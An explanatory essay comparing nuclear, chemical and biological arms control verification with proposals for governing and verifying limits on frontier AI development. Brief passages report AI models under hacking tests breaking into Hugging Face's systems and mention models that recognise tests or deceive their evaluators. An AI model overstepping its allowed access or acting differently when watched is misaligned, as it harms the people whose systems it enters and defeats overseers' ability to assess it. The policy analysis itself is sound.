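In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role than the earlier theory did. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. She argues that such agreements become more likely when upheaval in one country, such as a new leader or mass unrest, makes its rivals less sure of what it will do, even if they don't believe the change is for the better.

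In another invented example, a deal is worth 10 if the other side complies. If it cheats, the loss is 20 without inspections and 4 with them, because inspectors give early warning. The inspections cost 2.

| Chance that the other side cheats | Value without inspections | Value with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −17 | −4.6 |
| 50% | −5 | 1 |
| 10% | 7 | 6.6 |

A government that is almost certain its rival will cheat will not sign an agreement. If upheaval lowers its estimate of that risk to 50 percent, a deal becomes worth trying, but only with strict inspections. Vaynman calls this "risking". States that already trust each other can rely on informal restraint. When upheaval makes them less certain, they "hedge" by writing the arrangement down and adding light monitoring, such as exchanges of information.

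Vaynman opens with the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued over whether the new Soviet leadership was sincere. Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republican losses of 1986 meant for Reagan. Vaynman thinks this uncertainty on both sides probably helped the treaty.

The years just before fit her argument poorly. Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and the first INF talks collapsed during that upheaval. Her claim is about averages, so one failure doesn't refute it. The claim also applies only when there is a form of monitoring both sides can accept, and in 1983 there was none.

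### START and New START

The INF Treaty gave both militaries practice with inspectors on less important weapons before they opened their long-range missile bases. START, which took effect in 1994, cut deployed warheads from about 12,000 on each side to 6,000. Each government declared where its missiles and bombers were, and the other checked these declarations with satellites and with visits, during which inspectors mostly counted and measured things.

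Under START, each missile was counted as carrying the largest number of warheads its type had been tested with, which was ten for the heaviest Russian missile. New START, in force from 2011, set a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads and let inspectors count the warheads actually on a missile. The host could put soft covers over the warheads before the count, which hid their design but not their number. No treaty covered warheads in storage, because neither the United States nor Russia would let foreigners into the buildings that hold them.

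The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no verification of its own and depended on START's. American intelligence agencies judged that they could not confidently check Russian compliance once START ended, but they expected Russia to comply anyway to save money. Such an expectation may be enough when a government wants to shrink its arsenal with or without a treaty.

### How the treaties ended

INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, ten years after the last missiles were eliminated. After 2010 the United States learned that Russia was developing a new missile with a range the treaty banned. Gottemoeller raised it with Russian officials more than 20 times between 2013 and 2016, and they did not admit it existed. Later they acknowledged the missile but denied that it broke the treaty. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

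She thinks the end of inspections left the treaty open to violation. Inspectors might have made cheating riskier, but they had only visited declared sites. American intelligence found the missile without them, but the United States had no way to make Russia give it up.

New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States and Russia extended the treaty in 2021 for the five years its text allowed, but in August 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspectors return. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. He complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian bases while helping Ukraine attack them with drones.

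Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict that complaint, since a war makes information about a bomber base more valuable to an enemy. But Putin also tied the suspension to Western support for Ukraine in general, and no change to the inspections could have resolved that. The procedures had worked for a decade, but relations between the two governments had since collapsed.

When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding most of its own data. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty ended if Washington did the same. President Trump called this a good idea, but when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 he asked for a new and better treaty. American officials have wanted to include China in the next treaty, but China has shown little interest in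 limits while its arsenal is much smaller than those of Russia and the United States.

### How reliable was the verification?

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews test bans, American-Russian limits, and treaties under which other states promise never to build nuclear weapons. In each category, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure and detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. For the American-Russian treaties, the strongest systems were those used for INF, START and New START, and the violation was a Russian missile that breached INF.

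All the strongest systems grew out of weaker ones, some of which failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency originally checked only the nuclear sites that a government declared. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria built secret sites while under this system, and Iraq came close to a bomb. The weakness lasted about 20 years, until the scare over Iraq led governments to negotiate the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit a much wider range of places at short notice.

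Baker cautions that the public would not know about a violation that stayed secret. A government that builds a bomb to deter its enemies has reason to announce it, but Israel and South Africa were slow to do so. Baker also notes that neither side is widely believed to have attempted the most serious violation of the American-Russian treaties, an arsenal far above the limit, so the inspections were never tested against one. The Additional Protocol has also been tested little, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under it. Inspectors found traces of undeclared nuclear work there but could not establish the details because Iran cooperated only in part.

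The good record may also owe something to selection. Governments that accept the strictest inspections are probably those with the least intention of cheating.

### What "needed both" means

Limiting nuclear arsenals required both a workable method of checking and governments that wanted limits, but the two were not equally scarce at every stage. The Soviet Union's determination to get its own bomb was the larger obstacle in 1946. By the 1960s the American and Soviet governments both had reasons to limit the arms race, but neither could safely accept the inspections that an agreement required. In the INF talks they overcame both obstacles within a few years.

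Neither policy design nor political will could sustain an agreement alone. American intelligence detected Russia's violation of the INF Treaty, but the treaty still ended, and New START had the most refined inspections of the series when Russia stopped allowing them. There is less evidence on whether political will can work without verification. The Moscow Treaty relied on START's inspections. Russia's promise to respect New START's limits after 2023 lasted only as long as the treaty did, and American confidence in that promise depended increasingly on satellites.

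If the two governments return to negotiations, they will face the design problem of counting stored warheads, which they have so far avoided. Satellites can't do this, so a treaty that covers stored warheads would need inspectors inside buildings that both countries have always kept closed.

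## Why chemical weapons got inspectors and biological weapons did not

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war, and for decades diplomats discussed the two together. Separate conventions now ban possession of each. Nearly every state belongs to both conventions, governments condemn both weapons in much the same words, and the same officials often negotiate on both. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation of about 500 people in The Hague that sends out inspectors, while the Biological Weapons Convention has a support office of four in Geneva and no inspectors.

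### The ban of 1972

In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating on biological weapons separately from chemical weapons. Several armies held large stocks of chemical weapons and would not give them up without proof that others had done the same. Few generals wanted biological weapons, which act slowly and can infect the side that uses them, so a ban seemed possible without much checking. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

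The main article of the Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same anthrax culture can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. A state that suspects a violation can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. No state made such a complaint until Russia did in 2022.

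Biology only partly explains why the 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspectors. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections of its weapons in all arms talks of the period, so a chemical treaty signed that year would probably have had none either. The 1990s are a fairer comparison, because by then Moscow had accepted inspectors and governments tried to add them to the biological ban.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. An agency called Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and medicines, eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin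 admitted to the programme in 1992.

The ban may even have made the programme more valuable, since the Soviet Union's main rival had destroyed its own germ weapons. But the Soviet case doesn't prove that inspectors would have stopped the programme. In January 1991 American and British teams visited four Biopreparat sites and saw equipment hard to reconcile with peaceful research, including chambers for explosive tests. Their hosts had an explanation for everything, and the visitors left more suspicious but without a confession. A 1992 agreement for further visits broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories.

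### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in effect since 1997, also bans chemicals according to their purpose. Its lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine only what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely visit. The thresholds below are annual amounts, and those for Schedule 2 apply to most of the weapon ingredients on that list.

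| Group | Example | Civilian use | Declare above | Inspect above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none | 100 grams | 100 grams |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many | Very wide | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

In a routine inspection, the team compares a plant's equipment and records with its declaration and checks for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. The last group contains more than 4,000 plants. Inspectors choose among them partly at random, and in the years before the pandemic a typical plant had roughly a 4 percent chance of a visit each year. Inspectors also watched governments destroy their declared stockpiles, which totaled about 72,000 tonnes. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

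Any party can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The organisation's council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. Under the 1996 test ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection needs the approval of that treaty's council. The host may cover equipment, switch off computers and limit which rooms the team enters, a practice called managed access, but it must then make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means.

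Governments tested these procedures before agreeing to them. From the late 1980s they ran trial inspections at their own chemical plants to learn which records inspectors needed and which secrets they might see. Britain practised challenge inspections at military bases and found that managed access could protect most secrets. The United States proposed very intrusive inspections in 1984 but later grew worried about its own secrets, so it also came to favour managed access.

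The chemical industry took part in the trials and helped draft the rules. At a 1989 conference in Canberra, its representatives promised to support a ban. They wanted no association with poison gas, and they used their influence to protect trade secrets. The convention stops members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, much as the Montreal Protocol does with CFCs. American manufacturers warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, and they lobbied the Senate, which approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

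The system has not stopped all cheating, and no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept part of its programme and used sarin again in 2017. Russia declared its stockpile destroyed that year, and in 2018 Britain accused it of using a nerve agent in Salisbury.

### What makes biology different

A biological arsenal can be very small. In 1993 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores, spread over Washington on a clear, calm night, could kill one to three million people. It estimated that 1,000 kilograms of sarin could kill 3,000 to 8,000.

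A state also needs no stockpile, because germs multiply. If a culture doubles every hour and has enough room and food, one gram becomes

2²⁰ grams ≈ 1.05 tonnes

in 20 hours. The owner can kill the whole batch with steam or bleach in much less time than it took to grow. Under the chemical convention, a host can take up to 108 hours after a challenge team reaches the country before letting it into the site. That delay would be far more useful to someone cleaning a fermenter than to someone dismantling a nerve agent plant, although genetic traces of a germ may survive the cleaning.

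Vaccine makers, breweries and weapons programmes can all use the same fermenters. Chemical plants are dual-use too, but nerve agent ingredients are toxic and corrosive enough to require special equipment, and only a limited number of plants make them.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory of dual-use technology, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), helps to organise these differences. They rate a technology on two features. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military from its civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors must look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use it, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see, and therefore how severely inspection conflicts with secrecy. They applied the scheme to 24 technologies, splitting some by period to get 29 cases.

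| | Few uses | Built into many activities |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since 1970 | Secrecy is the main problem: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Detection is the main problem: nuclear fuel, chemical weapons | Both problems: biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons |

They call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". It contains five cases but only one arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. They count the convention as support for the theory because it lacks working verification.

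Chemical weapons fit less neatly than the table suggests. Vaynman and Volpe describe both chemical and biological agents as weapons for specialised units that are closely related to products used throughout the civilian economy. But they class chemicals as niche, because of their narrow military role, and modern biotechnology as integrated. If civilian use counted equally for both, chemicals would move much closer to the dead zone, yet they have the most extensive inspections of any weapon with such a large civilian industry. Vaynman and Volpe explain this by noting that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect trade secrets. Negotiators can therefore sometimes design around the problems that integration creates.

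### From expert study to draft protocol

In 1991, supporters of verification wanted to negotiate an addition to the ban on biological weapons. The United States blocked this, arguing that no international system could verify compliance, and agreed only to a technical study. A group of government experts known as VEREX met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures, including satellite surveillance, declarations, interviews and sampling. They found that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations might help. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, calls the results vague and inconclusive, and says the study mainly kept verification under discussion until American policy changed.

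US policy changed under President Clinton. His administration also doubted that anyone could verify the ban, but thought that more openness would deter some violations. Talks on a protocol began in 1995, with the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. Governments would declare some of their most relevant sites, accept occasional visits to them, and face investigations if another party accused them of cheating. Supporters expected these measures to make a secret programme riskier, even if inspectors found few violations during visits.

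In July 2001 speakers representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states backed the compromise as the basis for a final decision. The United States then rejected it. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the speech by the American negotiator Donald Mahley, gives several reasons:

- The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they changed too often for any list to stay accurate.
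- Visits would mostly go to countries with large biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to be building weapons.
- Visitors could learn trade secrets from something as ordinary as a plant's layout or capacity.
- Declarations could expose weaknesses in American defences against germ attacks.

Mahley also described a "twice-removed randomness", because governments would declare only some relevant sites and inspectors would visit only some of those. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 500 and receives 50 visits a year. A site picked at random would have a 0.5 percent chance of a visit, and a secret weapons laboratory would have a smaller chance because its owners would try not to declare it. The objection is sound for visits but applies less to investigations, which would go to places under suspicion.

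He overstated the contrast with chemicals. He said that inspectors regularly visited every chemical plant of concern, which is roughly true of plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals. For thousands of other plants, the Chemical Weapons Convention also relies on random inspections.

### Too hard to verify, or unwanted?

The American government claimed that the protocol was too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive for everyone else. Both complaints can be true, because inspections can intrude on those who comply with the rules and still miss those who don't. Mahley said his government had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that they would still not give accurate or complete information.

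That September, news reports supported both complaints. The Pentagon had built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment to see whether anyone would notice, and the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study it. The Nevada plant suggested that a small programme would be very hard to find. The projects also gave the US government something to hide, because other governments could reasonably have asked whether a copied bomb was purely defensive.

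The change test points to political will. Three successive American administrations had roughly the same doubts about whether the biological weapons ban could be verified, but George H. W. Bush's refused to negotiate, Clinton's joined the negotiations and George W. Bush's left them. They disagreed about whether an imperfect verification system was worth its drawbacks.

The objection test can't give a clear result, because Mahley said no modification would make the protocol work and so named no version his government would accept. In December 2001 the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, which suggests it opposed more than the details of one text.

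American consent might not have saved the protocol, however. Ward, whose account is sympathetic to Washington, argues that other states would have blocked it. Russia wanted investigations to require authorisation from the Security Council, where it has a veto, and later proposed to exclude evidence from defectors. It also wanted to define permitted quantities of germs, which would mean little because germs can multiply a millionfold in a day.

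Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted to subject national export controls to international review and dissolve the Australia Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their controls. A group of developing countries proposed giving technical assistance visits priority over random visits. The talks ran by consensus, so any of these states could have blocked an agreement. Ward's prediction is plausible but convenient for the United States, whose withdrawal meant that the others never had to accept or reject one. Rissanen's *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* lists Iran among the harshest critics of the American decision.

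American drug companies opposed routine visits, and unlike the chemical manufacturers, they faced no trade penalty if the United States stayed out. Their fear of losing trade secrets may have been reasonable, since a company's most valuable secret can be a single strain or the method for growing it. But Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and Brazil held trial visits at biological sites in the 1990s and generally found that hosts could protect such secrets.

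How well the protocol could have worked depends on the size of the programme it was meant to catch. Iraq provides the best evidence on large programmes. It passed off its main germ weapons plant as an animal feed factory for years, even though UN inspectors visited. By 1995 the inspectors had established from trade records that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient for cultures, which was far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted that July that it had produced germ agents, a month before a defection exposed most of the rest of the programme. Those inspectors had much stronger powers than the protocol offered, because Iraq had lost a war.

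A system of declarations and investigations would probably have created a real risk of detection for a programme the size of Biopreparat, which had dozens of sites and thousands of potential informers, but not for a laboratory the size of the Nevada plant. Governments therefore had a flawed but useful design for dealing with large state programmes and too little will to adopt it. Design is still the main obstacle to dealing with small programmes.

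### The working group of 2022

Governments returned to verification in earnest only in December 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the ban on biological weapons. The group covers seven subjects, including verification, and it too decides by consensus. By the end of its ninth session, in August 2026, it had still not adopted a final report.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the group had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, either formally or in informal talks, though none of it counts until states accept the whole. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the references to legally binding measures. Export controls remained in dispute, as in the 1990s. The last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

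The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would not create inspectors even if it succeeded. It recommends setting up another working group, which would consider declarations, on-site checks and investigations, then report to the review conference after next, expected in 2032. The support office would grow from four people to seven. The draft also encourages governments to try out verification measures with industry, as negotiators of the chemical weapons ban did in the 1980s.

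## What workable designs exist for governing AI

Proposed rules for AI fall into three kinds. Disclosure rules, which several governments already have, make companies tell regulators or the public what they are building, report serious incidents and let outsiders check. Threshold rules require safeguards, or a halt, once a system can do something dangerous, but they depend on measurements that nobody can yet make reliably. An international limit would hold frontier development below an agreed level in every participating country and verify compliance. This would need some equipment that so far exists only as prototypes or drawings.

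### Disclosure, incident reports and audits

AI companies create models through training, a computation that can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. The amount of computation, or compute, is easier to measure than what a model can do, so lawmakers use it to decide who must report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the main examples. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden ordered similar reporting in the United States in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, but it does not require an outside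 audit.

China regulates companies that offer AI services to the public. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (The Indian Express) that these companies may have to file documents and pass a security assessment before launch, and that regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own use seems to fall outside these rules.

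Legislators therefore have working texts to copy. Their main weakness is that regulators depend on what companies tell them. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check a reported compute figure or discover an unreported training run. A company may also not know that it has something to report. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked it to the tests.

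Outside audit is the least developed part. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only when developers agree. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with the access of an employee. According to the Tech Policy Press article, a team its writer helped to assemble for that kind of work had neither the funding nor the access. Such audits lack money and permission more than they lack a method. However, the most demanding audits are not yet feasible, according to the designers of a four-level scale that Ansari describes. Its top level combines surprise inspections with destructive tests of sample chips.

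Governments have made less progress on warning each other. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents. By mid-November it was not operating, and the two sides relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* sets out a structure they could use, with a coordinating group and technical, industry and cybersecurity subgroups, adapted from an existing forum where the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea.

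### What a capability threshold needs

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed a threshold rule for automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Analysts would identify the activities likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to safer work. Amodei's proposal also includes checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities.

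Whoever writes such a rule must define the capability precisely enough to test it and choose the score that triggers action. They must also specify who runs the test, at what stage of development, what the company must do if the score triggers action, and what evidence would let it resume. Lawyers can draft most of this, but it is harder to get a score that accurately reflects the capability.

Tests saturate: systems reach the top of the scale, and the score stops being informative. IFP notes that current models significantly outperform human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. These models would already have crossed a threshold set at expert level on that test. But neither this result nor a higher score from the next model would establish that an untrained person could make a virus with the model's help. Researchers can write harder questions, but scores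 on the new test aren't directly comparable with the old ones, and any rule that names the old test has to be rewritten.

Results also depend on scoring. Suppose a model completes a simulated cyberattack in 10 percent of attempts. If testers give it 20 independent attempts and count any success, the figure becomes

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A rule triggered at 50 percent would apply under one method and not the other. Both figures are correct, and the better choice depends on whether a real attacker could keep trying. IFP reports a similar disagreement over the pace of progress. Anthropic's measurements suggested that its Mythos models had begun a steeper trend, while the research organisation Epoch AI had seen no recent speed-up by August 2026. If a rule had required a halt when progress accelerated, the companies could have argued for whichever measure showed no acceleration.

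Showing that a system is safe is harder still. Developers can write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use, but there is no agreed standard for how much evidence a highly capable system needs. If testers run 1,000 trials and see no harmful act, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent (with 95 percent confidence). At that rate, a system that carries out a million tasks a day would cause 3,000 harmful acts daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. If a model can recognise a test, more trials of the same sort provide very little evidence of safety. A Chinese government committee's non-binding AI safety framework lists models that deceive their evaluators among the risks.

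*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues for using compute to trigger a pause, rather than tests for dangerous capabilities, because tests can't reveal dangers that nobody has thought of. Developers also know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, and that figure leaves less room for argument than a test score. The paper still recommends a broad set of tests to decide when to lower the compute threshold, with a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Such a margin is reasonable, but it halts more systems that would have turned out harmless, so it takes more political will to adopt.

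### Verifying a limit: from 2023 to 2025

Proposed international agreements are also usually based on a compute limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training and some dangerous research while keeping current, safe applications. Because the members would not trust each other, much of the proposal concerns verification.

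An early proposal for verifying AI training appeared in Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification, which drew lessons for training that uses thousands of specialised chips. It relied on features inside the chips, as in a scheme by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which a chip's built-in software would periodically save a snapshot of the model's weights. Inspectors would collect these snapshots from a sample of chips and check that they matched the training the company had declared. Baker estimated that inspections would cost about as much as states accept for nuclear energy, or less, but only if engineers found affordable ways to check chips without exposing what users did with them. Strong nuclear inspections had grown out of weak ones, so Baker advised states to start with an incomplete system and give it legal powers that would let them close the gaps quickly.

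Researchers have since put less weight on new chip features. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) add in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so neither side could be sure that a new feature had no hidden purpose. They favour separate devices, such as monitors on network cables. Factories with older equipment could make these under joint supervision, perhaps after only several months of focused effort.

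*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four parts. Verifiers must confirm that declared models were trained as their developers describe, that those models meet the rules, that known data centres are doing nothing else, and that no large hidden data centres exist.

### Declaring data centres and counting chips

Each state would begin by listing its large data centres, with each one's location, number of chips and power supply. Inspectors could then visit and count the chips, which Ansari considers possible today. Electricity records and infrared images of waste heat give a rough check on a site's size, although electricity use alone can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate modelling. Governments may not like revealing the sites, but Baker points out that nearly all states already tell inspectors where their nuclear energy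 facilities are.

The chips are easier to count than most products because few factories can make them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could produce the relevant generations. Inspectors would compare the manufacturers' production and sales records with the numbers that states declared.

The count has to be quite accurate. Suppose the records show a million chips in a country that has declared 960,000. If each missing chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then in 90 days the 40,000 chips could perform

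40,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

A 4 percent discrepancy would therefore be enough for a training run 12 times the size of the EU's threshold.

Engineers could also check where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method would help with chips that have the right security features, but it would do little about older chips or those already smuggled. Some buyers have obtained chips through third countries despite American export controls.

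### Checking use without seeing secrets

A data centre may hold a company's most valuable model, its customers' data and military work. An inspector who could read all of that might learn far more than whether the owner was complying. Harack and colleagues describe a procedure meant to avoid this:

1. For each job, the operator computes a short string from the code, data and weights and gives it to the verifier. The string reveals nothing about the contents, but any change to them would produce a different string.
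2. Trusted devices in the data centre make sure that the strings cover what the machines really did.
3. The verifier selects jobs to check. The operator sends the real files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the files match the strings and test whether the job broke any rules. Only the result comes out.

Checking a small sample of records can catch a large violation. If a secret training run requires 500 false records, a verifier who checks 1 percent of all records at random has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of them. With only 20 false records, the chance is 18 percent.

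AI programs often give slightly different results when rerun, because chips round numbers in varying orders. This was an obstacle to verification, since a cheat could blame any mismatch on the noise or hide messages in it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier who knows certain details of the original run can reproduce it down to the last bit. The result applies to inference (running a finished model), not to training. The network devices, which would record a cluster's traffic for later checks, are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for one.

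Sensors can be used to look for undeclared work without reading any data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Earlier detection software learned from examples of AI training, and in one study it caught only 43 percent of training that the operator had disguised in a way new to the software. Kimpson's software learned only what permitted work looked like and flagged everything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work on the test day, typically within three seconds.

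When Kimpson mixed 18 samples of training, a minute and a half in all, into the 340 samples of normal activity that set the monitor's alarm level, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. This attack is realistic because inspectors would have to record those samples on the operator's own chips. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip, a rate that would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour across 100,000 chips. Kimpson used a very small model and did not test an operator who adapts to the monitor.

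Larger trials have begun. Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines network monitors with repeated computations on a rack of H200s, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo builds this equipment, so it has an interest in the field's success. The article also describes a more demanding test by the start-up Lucid Computing, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including the failures.

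### Finding undeclared sites

Monitors in declared data centres cannot detect a data centre that a state has kept secret. Nuclear inspectors had the same difficulty with Iraq. Verifiers would have to look for missing chips, unexplained electricity use and waste heat, and rely on spies, interviews and informers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but how well such programmes worked would depend on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal they were.

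The search becomes much harder if developers can divide training among many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will soon be able to do this with little loss of efficiency. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, so the assumption may be too pessimistic. But a treaty meant to last for decades would have to allow for the possibility.

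| Task | Usable now | Prototype or design | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare and inspect data centres | Visits, electricity records, satellite images | Tamper-proof enclosures for servers | Agreed rights of entry |
| Count and locate chips | Sales and customs records | Chip registry, location by signal delay | A full account of chips already sold |
| Check how chips are used | Cloud companies' billing records | Current sensors, repeated computations, network monitors | Tests on full-size clusters, a neutral data centre, tamper-proof meters in chips |
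| Find hidden sites | Intelligence, whistleblowers, interviews | | A reliable way to find small, scattered sites |

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Ansari points out that waiting is also risky, because counting chips works well only while a few companies make nearly all of them.

### Compute limits wear out

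Even a perfectly verified compute limit loses its effect as programmers learn to build the same capability with less computation. Suppose that a dangerous system now takes C operations to train, that the limit is L, and that the compute needed halves every h years. A developer could build the system legally after

t = h × log₂(C/L) years

With C at 10²⁶ and L at 10²⁵, the limit holds for 3.3 years if the requirement halves every year, or 2.2 years if it halves every eight months.

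Ansari lists four other ways developers can stay under a limit: improving an existing model with a small amount of extra training, transferring abilities from a large model to a smaller one, enlarging a model after its main training, and using more compute when the model runs. A treaty that counted only the main training run would miss all of them.

Regulators could lower the limit regularly. The AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold without a new law, much as the Montreal Protocol's parties could tighten their schedules without fresh ratification. Lower limits make verification harder, though, because violations need fewer chips and smaller buildings. They also bring more legitimate users under the rules. Regulators could instead restrict the research that produces the efficiency gains, as Scher and colleagues propose for dangerous work. But research can take place on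 a laptop or a whiteboard, so counting chips would not reveal it.

### What would replace frontier AI?

People kept their refrigerators when they gave up CFCs, and companies could likewise keep running their existing models if frontier AI development were halted. But a halt would sacrifice future benefits, such as new drugs or faster economic growth. A substitute would have to deliver much of that benefit without the danger.

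IFP proposes using the chips and engineers that would otherwise automate AI research to run existing models for more customers, or to build specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It argues that innovation as a whole need not slow down if this happens. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) similarly suggests a list of permitted kinds of training, including training for medicine and for writing code that comes with a mathematical proof of correctness.

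These substitutes would cover part of the loss. Owners could still earn money by renting out their chips, which would make a halt less of a burden. But specialised systems aren't always harmless, and IFP itself notes that current models can design working viral genomes. Regulators might have to restrict a replacement later, as they did with the HCFCs that replaced CFCs. A specialised system also wouldn't satisfy a government or company that wants the most capable general system because its rival might get one. A mutual halt would reduce that motive, provided each side believed the other had stopped.

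The closest equivalent to HFC-134a would be a frontier system as capable as the dangerous one but demonstrably safe. A limit would give companies a reason to work on such a system, as the Montreal Protocol did for refrigerants. But nobody can yet measure the safety of a highly capable AI system to a standard that others accept, whereas chemists could measure the chlorine in a candidate molecule.

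### Is basic verification enough to begin?

The AI Frontiers article, a guest commentary, argues that a slowdown needs no new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and could read messages, code and records of chip use. Chip sales records, satellite images and electricity data would help expose hidden projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also concludes that states could probably verify many agreements, even if they needed to do so very soon, given substantial political will and some cooperation from the countries they monitor.

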